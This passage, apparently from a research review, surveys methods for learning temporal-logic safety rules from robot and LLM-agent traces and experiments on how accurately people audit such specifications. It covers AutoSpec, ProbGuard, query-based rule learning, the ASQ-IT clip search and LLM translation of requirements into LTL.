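*LATMOS* (2025) learns a task automaton from the robot's observations, without hand-made predicates. This removes the risk that somebody chose the wrong predicates, but an auditor must then work out what triggers each transition.

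### Rules learned from language-model agents

Language-model agents carry out tasks by calling software tools, and each call leaves an entry in a log. These logs are a natural source of traces, but there is little evidence yet on learning safety rules from them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists this as an open research problem.

The most direct attempt is by Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*. Their system starts with rules written by experts and improves them using traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. In each round, it collects the traces that the current rules misjudge. ILASP, the logic programming system that Baert and colleagues used for traffic rules, then looks for predicates that separate the missed dangers from the false alarms. AutoSpec tries out edits with these predicates and keeps the best. For example, it can change a rule that blocks all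 destructive file operations into

destructive operation and not a temporary file.

The data were 191 traces from agents that run code and 100 from simulated household robots. Each domain had 16 to 24 hand-written predicates. Ma and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.98 for code and 0.93 for the household, compared with 0.70 and 0.49 for the experts' original rules. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe traces that the rules catch.

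The paper says the higher scores come from traces that AutoSpec had not seen, but the household score counts all 52 unsafe traces in the dataset, so it probably includes those used for learning. A separate test is more reliable. In it, AutoSpec learned from 70% of the traces and was evaluated on the rest, scoring 0.96 and 0.84. In the household domain, the rules missed about one unsafe trace in nine, and one alarm in five was false.

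The code test may also have been too easy. The safe examples came from a language model instructed to avoid triggering the security predicates, which favours any rule built from those predicates. Ten practitioners rated AutoSpec's rules 4.97 out of 5 for interpretability and a language model's explanations 3.45. They also suggested specific edits to the rules. But they saw the correct label for every trace, and the paper reports no test of whether their edits worked or whether they could find a faulty rule.

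In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) learned automata from 12 public datasets. Their method creates a starting state and one state for each type of action. It allows one action to follow another if that happened in the recorded traces, but drops most transitions that occurred only once. The automata had between 7 and 43 states and could reproduce at least 99.7% of the steps in new traces. They also rejected almost every trace whose steps had been shuffled.

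Whether an automaton could reproduce a run did not help predict whether the run had failed. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one, was about 0.50, the same as guessing. This is not surprising, since the automata were learned from failed runs as well as successful ones and describe what agents do, whether or not it is acceptable. Their state also records only the last action. Suppose an agent must get a customer's consent before issuing a refund. If it looks up the order just before the refund, the automaton is in the same state whether or not the customer agreed.

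The automata were more useful as a source of data for a classifier, which reached an AUROC of up to 0.94 using statistics about each state, such as how often the agent visited it and how many errors occurred there. On the only dataset with safety labels, it reached 0.89. The classifier combines many small decision trees and is much harder to inspect than the automaton, which an auditor can read.

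A simple monitor was also tested as a way to stop failing runs of a programming agent early. Its F1 score was 0.904, slightly below the 0.914 from flagging every run, which scores that high because 84% of the runs failed.

Two other projects learn Markov chains, which are automata with a probability on each transition. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) models a security-testing agent in 12 scenarios, with 20 runs of each. A language model first sorted the agent's actions and their results into categories, from which the chain was learned. The chain shows where the agent tends to get stuck or make inefficient choices, but any errors in the categories carry over into it. With only 20 runs per scenario, its probabilities are also rough. If an agent took a certain step in 6 of 20 runs, the true probability could plausibly be between about 12% and 54%.

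*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses such a chain to estimate the risk that an agent will soon reach an unsafe state, such as leaving the kitchen for too long with the stove on. Experts define the unsafe states and the predicates, so the program learns how the agent behaves but not which behaviour is acceptable. In simulated household tasks, a version that prompted the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept task completion at 80% of the baseline. A stricter version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

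Other tools for agents do not learn their rules from behaviour. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks traces against supplied temporal rules. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a language model extracts only the rules stated directly in the agent's instructions and tool descriptions. An auditor can compare each rule with the sentence it came from, but this method cannot recover precautions that nobody wrote down.

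## Experiments on whether people can read the specifications

Many papers on temporal logic describe their formulas as interpretable. To find out how many had tested this, Siu and colleagues searched a scientific literature database for work published from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers that made the claim. Three cited social science research in support, but none of the three used that research in its method. None of the 25 studies had people other than its authors interpret a formula. The search would have missed papers that use another word, such as "readable", but 0 out of 25 leaves little doubt about the usual practice. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse having a precise meaning with being interpretable to people.

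### Judging whether a rule guarantees a win

Siu and colleagues then ran the missing test. They asked 62 adults to judge specifications for a blue team that plays capture the flag on a grid. Blue wins by reaching the flag and bringing it home without running into a red opponent. Each case showed a starting position and an STL specification, and participants chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
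- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

Half of the 60 cases were valid, and each participant judged a random 30. The red opponents, where there were any, never moved. Before the test, participants learned the game and the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer, with an extra $25 for the best score.

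An invented case shows what the task demands. Suppose the robot starts at home and has to satisfy

F[0, 15] flag ∧ F[0, 30] home.

It must be at the flag at some point in the first 15 steps and at home at some point in the first 30. Most readers will picture a robot that fetches the flag and carries it back. But the robot is already at home at step 0, which satisfies the second half, so it may walk to the flag and stay there. The specification permits a loss and is therefore invalid. Nesting one requirement inside the other repairs it:

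F[0, 15] (flag ∧ F[0, 15] home).

If there are opponents, the specification also needs a clause about avoiding them. If the flag is 20 steps away, no plan can satisfy either version.

The average participant got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This was better than the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three answers, but worse than the roughly 50% they would have scored by answering "valid" every time.

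Unfamiliar symbols do not explain this result, because accuracy did not differ significantly between cases shown as formulas, as text and as decision trees. The text version translated every symbol into English and put each condition on its own line, while the tree put the conditions at its branches. Participants said afterwards that they preferred the text. They were most divided about the tree, which some found the easiest format and others the hardest.

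The length and nesting of the specifications had no significant effect either, though errors showed a slight trend upwards as the specifications became more complex. All were short, with 17 to 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News that they came to no more than a paragraph of text, much less than any real system would need.

### Approval of faulty rules

Participants were right more often than wrong when the specification was valid, but when it permitted a loss, they were wrong more often than right, by an even larger margin. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to approve a specification whether or not it is valid. They suggest that many participants stopped looking once they found one plan that satisfied the specification and won. In the invented case above, that plan is for the robot to fetch the flag and go home.

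In a safety review, approving a faulty rule is worse than rejecting a sound one, because rejection only wastes time, while approval puts the faulty rule on the robot. Suppose 10 out of 100 learned rules are faulty, and a reviewer approves 70% of the sound ones and 60% of the faulty ones. The reviewer passes 63 sound rules and 6 faulty ones, so 9% of the approved rules are faulty, compared with 10% before the review. The review has held up 27 sound rules and hardly improved safety. If the reviewer approved only 10% of the faulty rules, the share would fall to 1.6%. The number of faulty rules that readers catch therefore matters most, and overall accuracy doesn't show it.

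Participants more familiar with formal methods, the family of mathematical techniques that includes temporal logic, tended to be more accurate, but the rank correlation was weak (0.28). Participants rated their own familiarity, and Siu and colleagues lowered a rating when the person's explanation showed a misunderstanding, such as counting everyday arithmetic as formal logic.

The 13 participants who counted as familiar were very confident of their answers, and no less confident when they were wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. Thirteen people are a small sample, but the result gives organisations reason to doubt that an expert's confidence is evidence that a specification is correct.

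### Making readers construct examples

If people approve faulty rules because they stop at one good plan, making them look for more plans might help. In a 2024 follow-up led by Isabelle Hurley, Siu and colleagues borrowed a teaching method called active learning, in which students work with the material instead of only reading it. In the new game, a single robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary opponent. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications of 43 to 97 symbols and could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

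One group only gave answers. The other two groups had to support each answer by drawing runs on the map. A "valid" answer required three runs that satisfied the specification and won, and an "invalid" answer required one that satisfied it and lost. For one of these two groups, software checked every run and rejected those that broke the specification.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
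| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, and every group did better than the 50% expected from guessing. Drawing runs roughly doubled the time people spent but did not significantly improve accuracy.

The method may still be useful. The figures leave out eight people who gave up. Four of them were in the answer-only group, and excluding them may have made that group look better than it was. About 15 people remained in each group, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between 62% and 67% runs from −6 to +16 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a worthwhile improvement.

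The drawings give some idea of how people reached their answers. In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. Some missed a deadline by one step, and others ignored whole parts of the specification. In the group with feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 runs.

Drawing correct runs was not always associated with answering correctly. In the group without feedback, when a specification was valid, people who answered correctly were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it. When it was invalid, people who answered incorrectly were more likely to have drawn satisfying runs. The task design probably explains this. A faulty specification usually permits many winning runs, so someone who wrongly approves it can draw three of them without making a mistake. Someone who rejects it has to find a losing run that satisfies every clause.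 People could therefore sense a fault and answer correctly, but draw a run that the specification did not allow.

One participant described a better strategy: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." Like a model checker, this participant searched for a counterexample, which avoids the mistake of stopping at the first success.

In the 2024 study, accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so the approval bias did not clearly reappear. The bias may have been weaker in the new task, or the study may have been too small to detect it. Familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference either, but only seven participants rated theirs above the middle of the scale.

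The rise from 45% in 2023 to 65% in 2024 is not evidence of progress, because the two experiments were scored differently. Random guessing would score 33% in 2023, when there were three possible answers, and 50% in 2024, when there were two. In 2023, a participant who recognised a specification as invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit, but that judgement would have counted as correct in 2024. The games, specifications and participants also differed.

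A standard correction for guessing does not solve the problem. It assumes that people know a share k of the answers and choose at random for the rest, which gives

k = (0.45 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.18 for 2023 and k = (0.65 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.30 for 2024.

But people who lean towards "valid" are not choosing at random. If the 2023 participants had answered "valid" whenever they did not know the answer, their average score would almost certainly have been at least 50%.

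### Mistakes by people who know the logic

Most of these participants had little or no training in logic, but a separate line of research has studied people who have it. It began when two computer scientists attended a talk about LTL in robot planning. The speaker made a mistake when introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) then tested students from an applied logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before, most of whom worked in formal methods. The tasks were to decide whether a trace satisfies a formula, to explain a formula in English, and to write a formula for an English sentence.

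In two groups of students, 23% and 24% of the English explanations were wrong, as were 15% of the researchers' explanations. Writing formulas was harder, with errors in 47% of the answers from both student groups and 28% of those from the researchers. Several of the common mistakes would matter to somebody auditing the alarm rule:

- *Reading "until" as "weak until".* About half of the 57 students in the larger group overlooked the promise that the second part will happen. They would see no difference between the U and W versions of the alarm rule.
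- *Supplying a missing "always".* Without the G at the front, the alarm rule applies only to an alarm at the very first step. A reader who adds the G mentally will approve a rule that lets the robot drive off after every later alarm.
- *Reading "eventually" as "the first time".* For "the red light is on in exactly one state", 15 students and two formal methods researchers made the same kind of mistake. They wrote formulas such as F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which says that at some step the light is on and that it stays off afterwards. The light may have flashed any number of times before that step.

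These error rates compound in a longer specification. If a reader has a 15% chance of misunderstanding each clause, independently of the others, the chance of understanding all of a five-clause specification is 0.85⁵, or 44%. The true figure may well be higher, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had produced many mistakes in an earlier round. Their participants also worked without software or a practical purpose for the formulas. However, the formulas were much shorter than most learned ones.

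Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about traces to see whether trained people also tend to approve. Correct answers significantly outnumbered incorrect ones, except in one student group's answers about traces that did *not* satisfy the formula. This fits an approval bias, though a weaker one than among the capture-the-flag participants.

A follow-up covered four more groups. One of them, a class of beginners, took two tests and has two rows in the table below. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, report these shares of wrong answers:

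| Group | Checking one trace | Explaining a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced students, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Advanced students, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at a symposium on temporal logic | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Beginners with only a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Beginners after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, and those in the top three rows used a version of LTL for finite traces, so the rows cannot be compared with each other. In every row, though, checking a single trace was easiest, explaining what a formula means in general was harder, and writing a formula was hardest. Even at a symposium on this kind of logic, one explanation in five was wrong. The high error rates for writing are a concern if people are to correct specifications as well as read them.

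People make the same mistakes outside the classroom tests. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor with multiple-choice questions. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. The most common mistake, a missing "always", accounted for 29% of the wrong answers. The tutor picks questions that match each user's weaknesses, so the 23% is not an estimate of how often people in general misread LTL.

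### Following a decision tree

Studies of decision trees have produced more encouraging results, but for a different task. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a list of rules, and a neural network with its weights simplified to make the arithmetic manageable. For each policy, participants worked out which action it would choose in five given states. They rated the tree and the list as easier to interpret and use than the network, and they finished sooner with them. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have abandoned the task if given that version.

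Silva and colleagues report the ratings and the times but not how many predictions were right. Their study therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that a tree takes less effort to follow than even a simplified network, but it doesn't show how accurately people follow the tree.

A larger experiment did measure accuracy. It first appeared in Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, and Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, give a fuller account. The 231 participants, recruited online, watched a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane motorway. They then saw four clips of eight seconds each and predicted what the car would do next, choosing from five options. After that they repeated the four predictions with an explanation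 of the car's policy, which each person received in one of four formats:

- a decision tree;
- a text generated from the tree with a template;
- a simplified version of that text, with plainer language and indentation;
- a program made of if-else statements.

According to the statistical model, people with the tree got about 1.1 more of the four predictions right than people with the template text, and about 1.3 more than people with the simplified text.

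Tambwekar and colleagues also calculated a score that takes confidence into account. Each correct answer adds the participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and each wrong answer subtracts it. The score is the total with the explanation minus the total without it. For example, a participant who gets two answers right and two wrong without the explanation, each with a confidence of 0.6, has a total of 0. If they then get three right and one wrong with the explanation, each with a confidence of 0.8, their total rises to 1.6, so their score is 1.6. Compared with the simplified text, the tree scored 2.5 points higher and the program 1.4 points higher.

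Participants nevertheless rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. The capture-the-flag players had also preferred text but did no better with it. In both experiments, participants' preferences would have been a poor basis for choosing a format.

Trees may not be the best format for everybody. Participants with little experience of computing had better prediction scores with the simplified text than with the tree. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience, so this exception could apply to most of the sample, which is hard to reconcile with a general advantage for trees. The reported differences come from a regression that allows the effect of each format to vary with experience, so they may be more accurate for people who know some computing than for the average participant. A company that plans to show trees to machine operators should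 first test whether those operators can use them.

Half of the participants watched an introductory video in which the car reached the finish line, and the other half watched one in which it crashed. The same policy drove the car in both videos, so the tree described a policy that can cause a crash. Seeing the crash made participants view the explanations less favourably but did not affect their predictions. The experimenters did not ask anyone to find the part of the tree responsible for the crash, which an audit would require.

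### One output and every permitted run

These results are consistent if the tasks are considered separately. People with some instruction can usually predict an action, which means following one path through a tree, and check a trace, which means evaluating a formula on one sequence of states. People are bad at validating a specification, which requires deciding whether *every* run it permits is acceptable.

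To predict an action with a tree that is four tests deep, a reader makes four comparisons. To validate a specification for a 30-step game on a small grid, where the robot can move in four directions or stay put, a reader must account for 5³⁰ sequences of moves, about 9 × 10²⁰. Nobody can check them one by one, so the reader must reason about whole classes of runs and make sure that no class is missing. Finding more winning runs never proves a specification valid, because a single losing run makes it invalid. Stopping at the first good example, which is sensible for many everyday questions, is therefore dangerous here.

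The difference between the tasks also explains why trees seemed to help in one experiment and not in the other. A tree makes it easy to find the path for a given state, but like a text or a formula, it does not list the runs that can result when the robot follows it for 30 steps. This explanation rests on comparing separate studies with different people and policies. Giving the same participants both tasks, with the same specifications, would test it better.

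Rules about single moments may be easier to audit than the temporal rules in these experiments. A reader can inspect all three branches of the speed rule. But some of its faults appear only over time, such as letting the robot creep forward at a permitted speed until it touches somebody. None of these experiments measured how well people audit a constraint learned from demonstrations. Siu and colleagues wrote their specifications for the game, and the motorway policies came from a collection of trees put together by hand.

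The capture-the-flag task was artificial in that "Blue always wins" is an exact condition, so a computer could have checked every answer. The experimenters needed such a condition to mark the answers. Siu and colleagues point out that real intentions, such as completing a task safely, are much harder to write down. If such intentions were easy to write down, a verification tool could do the checking and nobody would need to read the specification. The researchers argue that people who struggle with an exact goal will probably do worse with a vague one.

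### Whether trained engineers would do better

Most participants in these experiments had less experience than someone hired to approve a safety rule would probably have. In the 2023 experiment, 49 of the 62 were unfamiliar with formal methods, and they had just learned the notation. More experienced readers make fewer mistakes. In the first study by Greenman and colleagues, the participants who were researchers did better than the students at every task, and in the capture-the-flag game, familiarity with formal methods was associated with higher scores.

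Older studies of the specification language Z, which Siu and colleagues review, had similar results. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did, and short courses taught people to read the symbols but not to interpret them correctly. In a class on formal specification, students recognised 89% of the symbols but interpreted only 63% of the incomplete operations correctly.

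However, experience with formal methods may be the wrong kind. Researchers in the field mostly write specifications or build tools that process them, and they seldom search a finished specification for loopholes by hand. Siu and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, that lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants might do better, because their work is finding cases that meet the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose.

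Knowledge of the application should help too. The players had never seen the game, so they didn't know what usually goes wrong in it. A traffic engineer who reads that a car must never drive slower than 74 km/h will immediately think of traffic jams. But familiarity can mislead. In the Z studies, trained computer scientists reasoned less strictly when a formula referred to real things, because they relied on what they knew about those things. An engineer who knows that robots stop after an alarm may not notice that a formula doesn't require it.

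The conditions of the experiments were also unlike those of a safety review:

- *Time.* In the 2024 study, people who only gave answers spent about two minutes on each specification, and those who drew runs with feedback spent about four. A safety engineer might spend days on one.
- *Practice.* Each participant took part in a single session. Much of the evidence that active learning works comes from courses that last a semester or more.
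- *Stakes.* Participants lost the same small amount for missing a fault as for raising a false alarm. Fear of causing an accident might make real reviewers less willing to approve.
- *Frequency of faults.* Half of the 2023 specifications were invalid, and participants did not know this. Real reviewers usually have some idea of how often the rules they receive are faulty.

Reviewers can also work in teams. If each of three people has a 60% chance of missing a fault and their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 22% of the time. But people who share a misconception will miss the same faults, as the audience did at the talk about robot planning.

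Most participants also worked without software, whereas an engineer could use a simulator, a model checker or a program that displays borderline runs. Such tools could search through possible runs for the reader, but Greenman and colleagues point out that they do not prevent every misreading. If an engineer misunderstands "until" and makes the same mistake in the robot's program and in the formula, the model checker finds that the two agree and reports no counterexample.

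## Auditing through examples, queries and translations

In every group that Greenman and colleagues tested, people made fewer mistakes when checking a single trace than when explaining or writing a formula. An audit could therefore have the reviewer judge whether a few traces are acceptable, without seeing a formula, while a program selects the traces and compares the answers with the learned rule. The choice of traces matters because a faulty rule can match the reviewer's judgments on thousands of ordinary ones.

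### Runs on which two rules disagree

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, choose the runs by comparing candidate formulas with each other. Angluin's L* needs a teacher who can judge a complete automaton, but their method asks only about single traces:

1. Start with some labelled traces. These can be random traces that a person has labelled or recordings that the engineer already has.
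2. List every LTL formula up to a certain size that agrees with all the labels. Take the smallest as the current hypothesis.
3. Pick a rival from the list and search for a trace that one of the two formulas accepts and the other rejects. If there is none, they mean the same thing, so drop the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, ask the person whether the trace is acceptable, and delete every formula that disagrees with the answer. If the hypothesis is one of them, the rival replaces it.
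5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no trace can separate the hypothesis from anything left on the list.

Their example is a service robot that must deliver each object, at a later step, before it picks up another:

G (pickup → X (¬pickup U deliver)).

The user first accepts a pickup followed by a delivery, and rejects a pickup and a delivery in the same step. Many formulas fit both answers. For the five below, three more traces are enough to find the right one:

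| Formula | pickup, nothing, deliver | nothing | pickup, pickup, deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| X deliver | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| G (pickup → X deliver) | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| F X deliver | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| G (pickup → F X deliver) | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| G (pickup → X (¬pickup U deliver)) | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The user accepts the first of these traces, which eliminates the top two formulas. The user also accepts the second, in which the robot does nothing, and this eliminates F X deliver. The user then rejects the third because the robot picks up a second object too early, leaving only the intended rule.

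The real list is much longer. In Roy and Huang's run, the program found the rule after 20 answers, including the first two. It needed 16 when the user also hinted in words that a delivery should follow a pickup. The program turned the hint into G (pickup → F deliver) and searched first among formulas consistent with it.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 rules. For 20 of them, the program could query any sequence of three kinds of event. The other 16 belonged to small simulated worlds, such as an office and a taxi service, where it queried only traces that could occur. Each run of the experiment started with ten labelled traces. When the method compared every rival formula, all 180 runs ended with a formula equivalent to the true one, at least on the possible traces.

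With arbitrary sequences, this took 6.2 further questions on average. The longest rules needed about 21 answers in total, although the program generated up to 5.1 million formulas for them. This is plausible because 22 answers that each halve the list would reduce 5.1 million formulas to about one. For the simulated worlds, the paper reports 2.5 further questions, which is probably too low because some runs had only five labelled traces in total, so the ten starting traces must have included duplicates.

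Random runs are a poor substitute for these questions. A reduced version of the method, which compared only three rivals per round, returned 135 wrong formulas in the simulated worlds. Sixty random test runs exposed three of them, and 300 exposed 21. The undetected formulas misjudged at most 0.2% of random runs. At that rate, 300 tests miss the fault more than half the time, so an engineer who checks learned rules by watching random simulations could easily approve a wrong one.

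### Wrong answers and missing formulas

Roy and Huang prove that if the intended formula is within the size limit, the full method ends with a formula equivalent to it. If the list contains n different meanings, the method asks at most n − 1 further questions. In the experiments, the limit was always one more than the size of the true rule, but nobody would know that size in practice.

The limit matters for the alarm rule, which needs nine symbols because Roy and Huang's language has no symbol for "weak until". With a limit of eight, the method would return either nothing or a different formula that agrees with every answer the user gave. Raising the limit takes a lot of computation. One run with a limit of nine generated 31.4 million formulas, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

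A formula learned in one environment may also be wrong in another. In the taxi world, "the passenger is eventually delivered" and "the passenger is eventually in the taxi and later delivered" accept the same possible runs, because a passenger cannot be delivered without getting in the taxi. The method cannot tell the two formulas apart there and may return either.

The most important assumption is that every answer is correct. In the experiments, a program rather than a person answered each question by evaluating the true formula, and Roy and Huang leave human users and wrong labels to future work. A wrong answer always eliminates the true formula, because it contradicts that formula, and the method cannot restore the formula afterward. If a distracted user accepts "pickup, pickup, deliver" in the example above, the surviving formula is G (pickup → F X deliver), which lets the robot collect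 many objects before it delivers any.

If a person answers each question wrongly with probability e, independently of the others, all 16 answers are correct with probability (1 − e)¹⁶. That probability is 85% for an error rate of 1%, 72% for 2% and 44% for 5%. To have a 95% chance of answering all 16 correctly, the person could make only about one mistake in 300 answers.

Advanced students in the classroom tests misjudged 2% to 3% of traces. They had a formula to check against, whereas a reviewer has only their own intentions, which may be unsettled. A reviewer who has never considered whether the robot may carry two objects at once will have to decide on the spot. Raising the question is useful, but a hasty decision stays in the rule.

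One remedy is to ask three people and take the majority answer. If each person independently errs 5% of the time, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time, and the chance that all 16 answers are correct rises to 89%. This triples the work and doesn't help when people share a misconception. Another remedy is to keep formulas that contradict one or two answers, as the learners for noisy data do, but the program would then need more questions to tell the remaining formulas apart.

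Wrong hints can also cause failures. When the program used them to narrow the search, the success rate fell to between 54% and 74%. They did no harm when the program used them only to decide which rivals to compare first.

### Borderline runs

A threshold can take infinitely many values, so a program can't list every rival specification. It can instead calculate the threshold values at which the verdict on a given run changes. *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples* (Mell, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) does this for searches through video recordings, such as searches for cars that turn in front of other cars. For each example, its system, Quivr, computes the parameter values at which the example switches from a match to a non-match. The example's label then rules out all the values on one side of that switch. If several searches still fit the labels, Quivr prompts the user to label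 more recordings.

The same idea could set the distance in the speed rule. Suppose reviewers accept a robot that passes a person quickly at 2.6 metres and reject one that passes quickly at 1.4 metres. The program next shows them a quick pass at 2 metres, then keeps halving the remaining interval. Five answers narrow the range for the threshold from 1.2 metres to less than 4 centimetres, which is finer than most people could judge from a video.

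To audit a finished rule, a program could use robustness scores, which are close to zero for runs that barely pass or barely fail. It would search a simulator for pairs of similar runs, one that passes and one that fails, and show them to reviewers without the verdicts. It should find at least one pair for each clause of the rule, and also look for passing runs that are close to several limits at once.

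For the motorway rule, one such pair would be two cars slowing for a queue, one at 75 km/h, which the rule accepts, and one at 73 km/h, which it rejects. Any driver would object to that distinction. A search near two limits at once would produce the car driving at 170 km/h about 19 metres behind another.

This search works only for limits that the rule already contains. Under the speed rule, a robot moving at 0.4 metres per second scores 0.1 whether it is a metre away from somebody or touching them. To find the case where it touches them, the program would have to compare the rule with an alternative that includes a minimum distance, or look for accepted runs unlike any demonstration.

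No experiment seems to have had reviewers use automatically generated borderline runs to find faults in a learned safety rule. Mell and colleagues evaluated Quivr's accuracy and speed on 17 search tasks. In the 2024 capture-the-flag study led by Isabelle Hurley, participants had to invent the runs themselves, and many of their drawings broke the specification. A program that supplies the runs would remove that difficulty, but it is not known whether reviewers would then catch more faults.

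### Letting people search for behaviour

Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) tested a related approach in which people choose what to look for. Their system, ASQ-IT, shows clips of a trained agent, such as a simulated car on a motorway. The user uses drop-down menus to specify how the clip starts, how it ends and a constraint on what happens in between. For example, a user can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and stays behind another vehicle throughout. The system converts the request into a temporal formula and then into an automaton, which it uses to search a library of recordings.

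In early trials, people typed their requests freely, but the requests were often too vague to convert into a formula. For example, one participant asked for clips in which a frog "takes time before jumping on a log". The menus prevent such vague requests and still allow 30,000 different ones for the motorway.

Amitai and colleagues first tested the menus on 38 people with no training in logic. After about ten minutes of instruction, participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each with four options, that asked them to match requests with clips or descriptions. About 90% of participants answered four of the questions correctly, and they did better than guessing on all six.

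About 90% of the wrong answers came from people either mixing up "behind" and "in front of" or ignoring the constraint on the middle of the clip. A reviewer who ignored that kind of constraint in a safety rule would miss most of what the rule requires. Specialists make mistakes with single traces too. An example in the paper says that a clip where the car leaves lane 1 satisfies "always lane 1" and a clip where it stays there does not.

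In the second study, 13 graduate students tried to find a planted fault. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to hit other vehicles. Eight students used ASQ-IT, and the other five watched clips of important moments selected by a program called HIGHLIGHTS.

| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected the exact trigger after two sample clips | 2 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
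| Named the exact trigger at the end | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |

Three HIGHLIGHTS users had the right answer but replaced it with a vaguer one. Users of the system complained that they couldn't get the clips they needed to test their ideas. The groups were too small to establish that ASQ-IT works better, and they differed from the start. But the result suggests that reviewers should be able to request a counterexample instead of waiting for one to appear.

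ASQ-IT searches recordings of what an agent did, so finding no clips of a behavior doesn't prove that the agent would never do it. To audit a specification, an engineer could connect similar menus to a model checker and request a run that the rule accepts even though the robot touches somebody. If the model checker found none, that would prove that the model contains no such run.

### Translation by language models

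Many reviewers would rather read a rule in English. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* describes translation from first-order logic into English as relatively straightforward, and the reverse as a longstanding challenge for people and machines. First-order logic uses "for all" and "there exists" instead of temporal operators. Most measurements for temporal logic are of the harder direction, from English to formulas. An audit needs English-to-formula translation when a reviewer describes a correction in words or gives a hint like the one about deliveries.

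In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), Newcomb and Ochoa had six language models translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each. The share of correct translations ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. For comparison, *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), the first study by Greenman and colleagues, tested researchers on a different set of sentences and found that 28% of the formulas they wrote were wrong.

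Other tests gave worse results. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), the older model GPT-4o translated 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a specially built translator whose output was well formed in 93.7% of cases but matched the intended meaning in only 27.8%, so passing a syntax check is weak evidence that a formula means what was intended. The scores also depend on how the translations are marked. Newcomb and Ochoa judged each formula by hand and allowed for different ways of formalising a requirement, whereas automatic tests usually compare each formula with a single reference.

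Newer models have replaced all of these and may well do better, but difficulty will probably still depend on the structure of the rule. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested several models on 1,475 formulas. Accuracy fell as formulas became larger, had more deeply nested temporal operators or needed larger automata. The length of the English sentence was a less consistent predictor of accuracy, so even a short sentence can still be mistranslated.

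### Faults that a fluent translation hides

The models in Newcomb and Ochoa's study did worst on a requirement that permits manual override of a system except under two special conditions. Only 17% of the translations were correct. With e and h for the two conditions, a typical wrong formula was

G ((automatic ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X override permitted).

In English, this means that override is permitted when the system is in automatic mode and neither condition applies. Most readers would assume that override is forbidden otherwise, but the formula doesn't forbid it. If e is true, the "if" part is false, so the formula places no restriction on override. A monitor that uses this formula would report no violation in exactly the situations that the requirement is about.

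An English translation can also hide a distinction that the formula makes. "After an alarm, the robot does not move until somebody resets the system" is a natural translation of the alarm rule with either "weak until" or "until", but only "until" counts a reset that never comes as a failure. A reviewer who approves the sentence has therefore not chosen between them. The reviewer could do so by judging a single trace in which the alarm sounds and the robot stands still until the recording ends, with no reset.

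A translation error does the most harm when a model translates a faulty rule into the sensible rule it resembles, because the reviewer then approves a sentence that no longer contains the fault. For example, the patrol formula with the misplaced "not" forbids only staying on the epoxy floor forever, but a model could easily translate it as "never drive on the epoxy floor". Such errors are plausible because language models learn from text in which sensible instructions are far more common than odd ones, but these studies did not measure how often they happen.

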